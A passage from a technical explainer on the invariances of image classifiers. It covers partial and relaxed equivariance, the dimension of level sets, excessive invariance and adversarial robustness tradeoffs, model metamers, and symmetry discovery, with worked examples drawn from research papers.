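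For ImageNet, quarter-turns are mostly extrinsic, since its photographs rarely show dogs or other objects upside down. This may be why full invariance reduced the accuracy of Nordström and colleagues' networks so little. Their hybrids were still 0.3 to 0.5 points more accurate than the invariant versions. Nordström and colleagues suggest this is because a hybrid can use the fact that the photographs are upright. For white blood cells, which have no upright position, their invariant network did better than the ordinary one on most measures.

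### Partial and relaxed equivariance

The hybrids are an example of *partial equivariance*, which keeps a symmetry only where it fits the data. Edges and corners appear in every orientation even when whole digits don't, so a designer can enforce the symmetry in the early layers and drop it later. Weiler and Cesa did this with a network equivariant to 16 rotations and their reflections. Dropping the whole symmetry after the fifth layer cut the error on upright digits from 1.68% to 0.68%, below the 0.82% of a comparable network with no rotational symmetry. On rotated digits, dropping only the reflections cut the error from 1.65% to 0.78%.

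The late layers of such a network can tell a 6 from a 9, but the label is no longer guaranteed to stay the same when the image is rotated by a half-turn. The last column of the table shows the effect of dropping the symmetry in the ImageNet experiments. The hybrid ViT-H gains 0.3 points on upright photographs and loses 13.4 on rotated ones, slightly more than the ordinary transformer loses. The explanation "this classifier ignores quarter-turns" is therefore false for the hybrid, although it is exact for the invariant version.

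The symmetry still helps researchers interpret the first half of the hybrid, where each feature family follows its transformation rule on every image, so one description covers all the turned and mirrored copies. From the layer where the symmetry ends, the copies can affect the label differently, so a researcher has to study each one separately.

*Relaxed equivariance* allows small violations instead of dropping the symmetry at a certain layer. A designer can relax the constraint only during training, which may help the network find better weights, or leave it relaxed in the finished network. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) measures the violation in a linear layer with weights W by the relative error

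‖Wρ_X(g)x − ρ_Y(g)Wx‖ / (‖W‖ ‖x‖).

Multiplying the weights or the image by a constant doesn't change this ratio. For the earlier neuron with weights 1.00, 1.01, 0.99 and 1.00, a quarter-turn changes the output by at most 0.02‖x‖, and ‖W‖ is about 2. So the relative error is at most 0.01 for every image, including images unlike any in the training data.

Such a bound guarantees less than invariance does, because a small change in the scores can change the label. If a quarter-turn can change each class score by at most 0.1, the label is certain to stay the same only when the winning score leads by more than 0.2. If "cat" leads "dog" by 0.15 on a photograph, the bound doesn't guarantee that the network will also label the turned copy "cat".

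## Invariances of image classifiers that no simple symmetry describes

Exact, partial and relaxed symmetries all concern transformations chosen in advance. Many other changes to an image leave a classifier's output the same, including some that replace the object in the picture.

### How many dimensions a symmetry covers

The *level set* of an image is the set of all inputs that give the same output as that image. If the network is invariant to a group, the level set contains the image's whole orbit, but it is usually far larger. For the pixel sum, the level set of (1,2; 3,4) contains every image whose pixels add up to 10, including the four rotated versions and (10,0; 0,0). Three pixels can take any values as long as the fourth makes up the difference, so the level set has three dimensions, while the orbit is four separate points and has dimension zero.

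A linear classifier for MNIST digits computes ten scores, Wx + b, from the 784 pixels of an image x. Adding d to the image leaves all ten scores unchanged if Wd = 0. This gives ten equations in 784 unknowns, so the solutions form a space with at least 774 dimensions. All combinations of shifts, rotations, stretches and shears form a group with only six dimensions. Even if the classifier were invariant to all of them, they would describe at most six dimensions of its level sets and leave at least 768 unexplained.

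Nonlinear networks have curved level sets of about the same dimension. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations* (2022) shows that, under its assumptions, the inputs with a given output form a smooth manifold. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021) adds that only nine of ten class probabilities are independent, because they sum to 1. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the level sets have 775 dimensions. A 224×224 colour photograph has 150,528 input values, so by the same count, the level sets of a classifier with 1,000 classes have at least 149,529 dimensions.

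Any function that reduces 784 numbers to ten has such level sets, and a good digit classifier should ignore most differences in slant, stroke width and noise. The count alone is therefore not evidence of a fault. It shows only how small a part of the level set an orbit can be.

A group does trivially describe the level sets of the linear classifier. The transformations that add a fixed solution d of Wd = 0 to every image form a group whose orbits are exactly the level sets. But specifying this group takes the ten rows of W, which are nearly the whole classifier, so the description is hardly simpler than the classifier itself.

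### Changing the object but not the output

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues built an invertible classifier to see what a level set contains. The classifier has as many outputs as inputs but uses only a few of the outputs as class scores. They combined the class scores of one image with the remaining outputs of another, then ran the network backwards to get a new image.

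The 2×2 images give a small example of this. The pixel sum, the diagonal difference, h and v together determine all four pixels. Suppose a classifier uses only the sum. The image (1,2; 3,4) has a sum of 10, and in the image (5,1; 1,1) the diagonal difference, h and v are all 4. Combining the first image's sum with those three values gives (5.5,1.5; 1.5,1.5), which looks like the second image but has the same output as the first.

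With ImageNet photographs, each new image looked like the photograph that supplied the unused outputs, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the photograph that supplied the scores. The network's error was 29.5%, similar to ResNet-18's 30.4%. Jacobsen and colleagues also found images of this kind for an ordinary ResNet-152 by adjusting pixels until the scores approximately matched.

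*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) describes paths from a photograph of one class to images that people would assign to any other chosen class. The network's confidence in the original class stays high along the whole path, and even along a straight line between the two images, so such images need not be isolated exceptions.

### A possible cause in the training loss

Jacobsen and colleagues blame *cross-entropy*, the standard loss for classifiers, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. It rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label, but not for using all the evidence. If s stands for the class scores and n for the unused outputs, the information that an image x carries about its label y splits into two parts:

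I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; n | s).

Training increases the first part. Once s predicts the labels of the training images, training does not require the network to move the remaining information about the label out of n. In their MNIST network, a second classifier that read only the unused outputs predicted the digit better than the class scores did.

Their remedy is to train the network so that this second classifier fails. They tested it on digits with an extra bright pixel whose position revealed the class during training but which was absent at test time. The invertible network misclassified 57.1% of the test digits with ordinary cross-entropy and 34.7% with the new loss. In a second test, background textures revealed the class during training and were shuffled at test time. There, the new loss reduced the error from 73.7% to 60.0%. The choice of loss therefore matters, but most of the error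 remained in both tests.

### Too sensitive or too invariant

Most research on misleading images concerns excessive sensitivity, the opposite of excessive invariance. An *adversarial example* is usually an image with a change that is too small to matter to people but changes the network's label. *Adversarial training* counters this by including such images, correctly labelled, in the training data. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that networks trained to resist small changes were more likely to miss changes that altered the correct label.

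The conflict arises because the distance between two images in pixel values is a poor measure of whether they show the same thing. Suppose that changing each pixel of a 3 by at most 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn it into a 5, while a thicker 3 differs from the original by 0.6 at some pixels. A network that labels the original correctly and keeps that label under every change of up to 0.4 must also call the 5 a 3. If it keeps the label only under changes of up to 0.3, it can tell the 3 from the 5, but it may still fail to recognise the thicker 3.

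Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this with 40 people in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For each of 100 MNIST digits, a program found a similar digit of another class, aligned the two, and changed the first towards the second within a fixed limit. An image's label counted as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on the new one. The last two columns show how often a network agreed with the people on the images whose label had changed. Binary-ABS is a network designed to resist small changes.

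| Permitted change | Images with a new label | Ordinary network | Binary-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels by any amount | 55 of 100 | 80% | 47% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | 21 of 100 | 33% | 0% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | 37 of 100 | 51% | 8% |

The second row is based on few images, but the pattern held for all the robust networks tested. Agreement with people fell further in networks trained to resist larger changes.

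One network provably labels at least 87% of the test digits correctly and keeps those labels under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees an invariance that the task doesn't have, much as a classifier invariant to half-turns must confuse 6 and 9. Unlike half-turns, these pixel changes don't belong to a group, because two changes of 0.4 in a row can add up to 0.8, which exceeds the limit.

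Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal this because MNIST digits are so uniform. The number of bright pixels, for example, helps to identify an 8 in MNIST even after changes of 0.4, although it isn't much help with handwritten digits in general. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training brought the robust networks closer to people's judgements, so learning a correct symmetry removed some of the wrong invariance, but networks trained to resist large changes still did worse than an ordinary one. Tramèr and colleagues ran these experiments only on MNIST, because no other image task then had networks with comparable robustness.

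### Model metamers

In research on colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to a person. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied the idea to single layers of a network. Starting from random noise, they adjusted the pixels until the layer's values matched those for a photograph. They kept a metamer only if the match was far closer than for random pairs of images and the network gave the metamer the same label as the photograph. People then assigned each metamer to one of 16 categories.

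For all ten standard image networks, people recognised metamers from early layers well. Their accuracy fell with layer depth, ending near the chance rate of 1 in 16. The networks recognised the metamers about as well as the photographs. Four networks trained without labels gave similar results, so training with cross-entropy on class labels can't be the only cause. Training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, didn't make the metamers easier for people to recognise.

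The dimension count explains part of this. In the linear classifier, each step of such a search changes the image only along combinations of the ten rows of W, so the initial noise remains in the other 774 dimensions. The result looks like noise because the level set necessarily contains noisy images. A noisy metamer therefore isn't evidence that a network confuses ordinary photographs.

But dimension can't explain why some networks produce more recognisable metamers than others of the same size. Adversarial training made metamers considerably easier to recognise, though never as easy as photographs, while training with random changes of equal size did not. Reducing aliasing in AlexNet also helped, mainly in the middle layers.

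The benefit of adversarial training need not conflict with the results on altered digits, because they come from different tests, and a network can improve on one while getting worse on the other. Feather and colleagues matched the activations of a whole layer without limiting how much the pixels could change, while Tramèr and colleagues studied the final label under small pixel changes.

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on other networks, which generally failed to recognise those from the late layers of an ordinary ResNet-50. Across 219 layers of the image networks, metamers that were hard for people to recognise were also hard for other networks. Many of the invariances therefore seem specific to one network rather than to the task. Other networks were better at recognising metamers from adversarially trained networks, which suggests that this training removes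 some of the network-specific invariances.

A good result on this test is less informative than a bad one, because a network that returned its input unchanged would have perfectly recognisable metamers but couldn't classify anything.

### Searches from 2025

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, looked for metamers shared by several networks by adjusting an image for each network in turn. They tested whether other networks, rather than people, could recognise the results. Late-layer metamers of single networks remained unrecognisable, but those shared by four convolutional networks were recognisable.

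Matching several networks leaves fewer dimensions free, which should bring the metamers closer to the original photograph, but matching four networks isn't enough by itself to make them recognisable. The common level set of four linear classifiers with ten scores each would still have at least 744 dimensions, and metamers matched to four vision transformers together were unrecognisable. After adversarial training, the transformers' shared metamers looked natural, but other networks often misclassified them.

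Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (*Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, 2025) avoided noise by searching only images that a generator could produce from 4,096 adjustable numbers. They looked for an image that was as far as possible from a reference image but preserved the activation of one output neuron, such as the one for "cup".

They applied the method to 77 output neurons of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The images it found differed more from the reference image, in pixel values, than any of the rotated, shifted or rescaled copies they tried. These images reduced the neurons' activation by 34% on average, so the neurons were not strictly invariant, but the most extreme copies reduced it much more. The standard transformations therefore missed the changes that the neurons tolerated best.

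When the method measured distance in pixel space, it mostly found changes in brightness and contrast. In a middle layer it found changes in texture and colour, and in a deep layer it found changes in viewpoint or in the number of objects. For one neuron, Tausani and colleagues also estimated how many dimensions these images spanned. An estimate that allowed for curvature was about ten times smaller than one that assumed a flat space, so a list of fixed directions would describe the set poorly.

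In a test with 25 people, images from the adversarially trained network were easier to recognise than those from an ordinary ResNet-50. This advantage shrank when the search used deeper layers. The unfamiliar invariances therefore remain after adversarial training, particularly those involving more abstract features.

### Photographs that vision encoders confuse

More recent image encoders also encode some real photographs alike despite clear differences between them. Researchers have collected pairs that CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions, encodes alike even though they differ in orientation, number, colour or viewpoint. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) reports that one version of CLIP scored 12.6% on a test with such pairs. Making its features more like those of DINOv2, an encoder trained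 without captions, raised the score only to 15.6%. Because the test consists of pairs that CLIP confuses, the low score doesn't show how common such pairs are.

*Data or Language Supervision* (2025) compared CLIP with DINO by looking for pairs of images that one model encoded very similarly and the other didn't. CLIP tended to group images with the same kind of object or the same written text, even in different styles, while DINO grouped images that looked alike, so the differences between their invariances are at least easy to name.

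The same kinds of encoders can treat two visibly different photographs as nearly the same and still lack a much simpler invariance, to rotation. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compared the features of images with those of their rotated copies, using CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Similarity fell as the angle grew in all four, most steeply in DINOv2. The features are therefore not invariant to rotation, though they could still be equivariant.

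### Could symmetry discovery complete the list?

A verified symmetry is therefore a true but partial description of a classifier. Its importance doesn't depend on how many dimensions it covers, since a pathologist may care more about one dimension of rotation than about 700 dimensions of faint noise. But the pathologist can't tell from a classifier's invariance to quarter-turns whether its output would change if the tissue changed.

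Software might be able to find the missing symmetries, as LieGG does for simple continuous ones. *Interpretable Discovery of One-parameter Subgroups* (2025) reports that most such methods look for compact groups, though one searches beyond affine transformations. *LieAugmenter* (2025) argues that the symmetries that method finds need further analysis before anyone can interpret them, and that a recent approach to nonlinear symmetries scales poorly and can't find discrete ones. *Learning Operators for Symmetry Discovery* (2026) moves the search from Lie groups to local symmetries.

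Even a perfect search would find too many generators. For the linear MNIST classifier, a generator is a matrix A that moves each image x in the direction Ax, and the scores stay the same for every image if WA = 0. Each of the 784 columns of A can then be any solution of Wd = 0, so there are at least 774 × 784 = 606,816 independent generators. All of them preserve the scores exactly, so the scores can't be used to pick out the few that a person could understand.

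Some of the invariances that Tausani and colleagues found have a simple form. A change in brightness and contrast replaces every pixel value p with sp + t, where s is positive. Except for pixels that reach black or white, these changes form a two-dimensional group, which a discovery method could reasonably add to its list. A change of viewpoint has no such formula, because the new pixels depend on the object's shape and on parts of it that the photograph doesn't show.

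The transfer results make a general list even less likely. Many metamers work for only one network, so researchers would often have to identify an ordinary network's late-layer invariances again after retraining, rather than reuse an earlier description. An invariance that only one network has can still be part of an explanation of that network. To find out whether an invariance reflects the task, a researcher can apply the same transformation to the inputs of a second, independently trained network and check whether its output changes.
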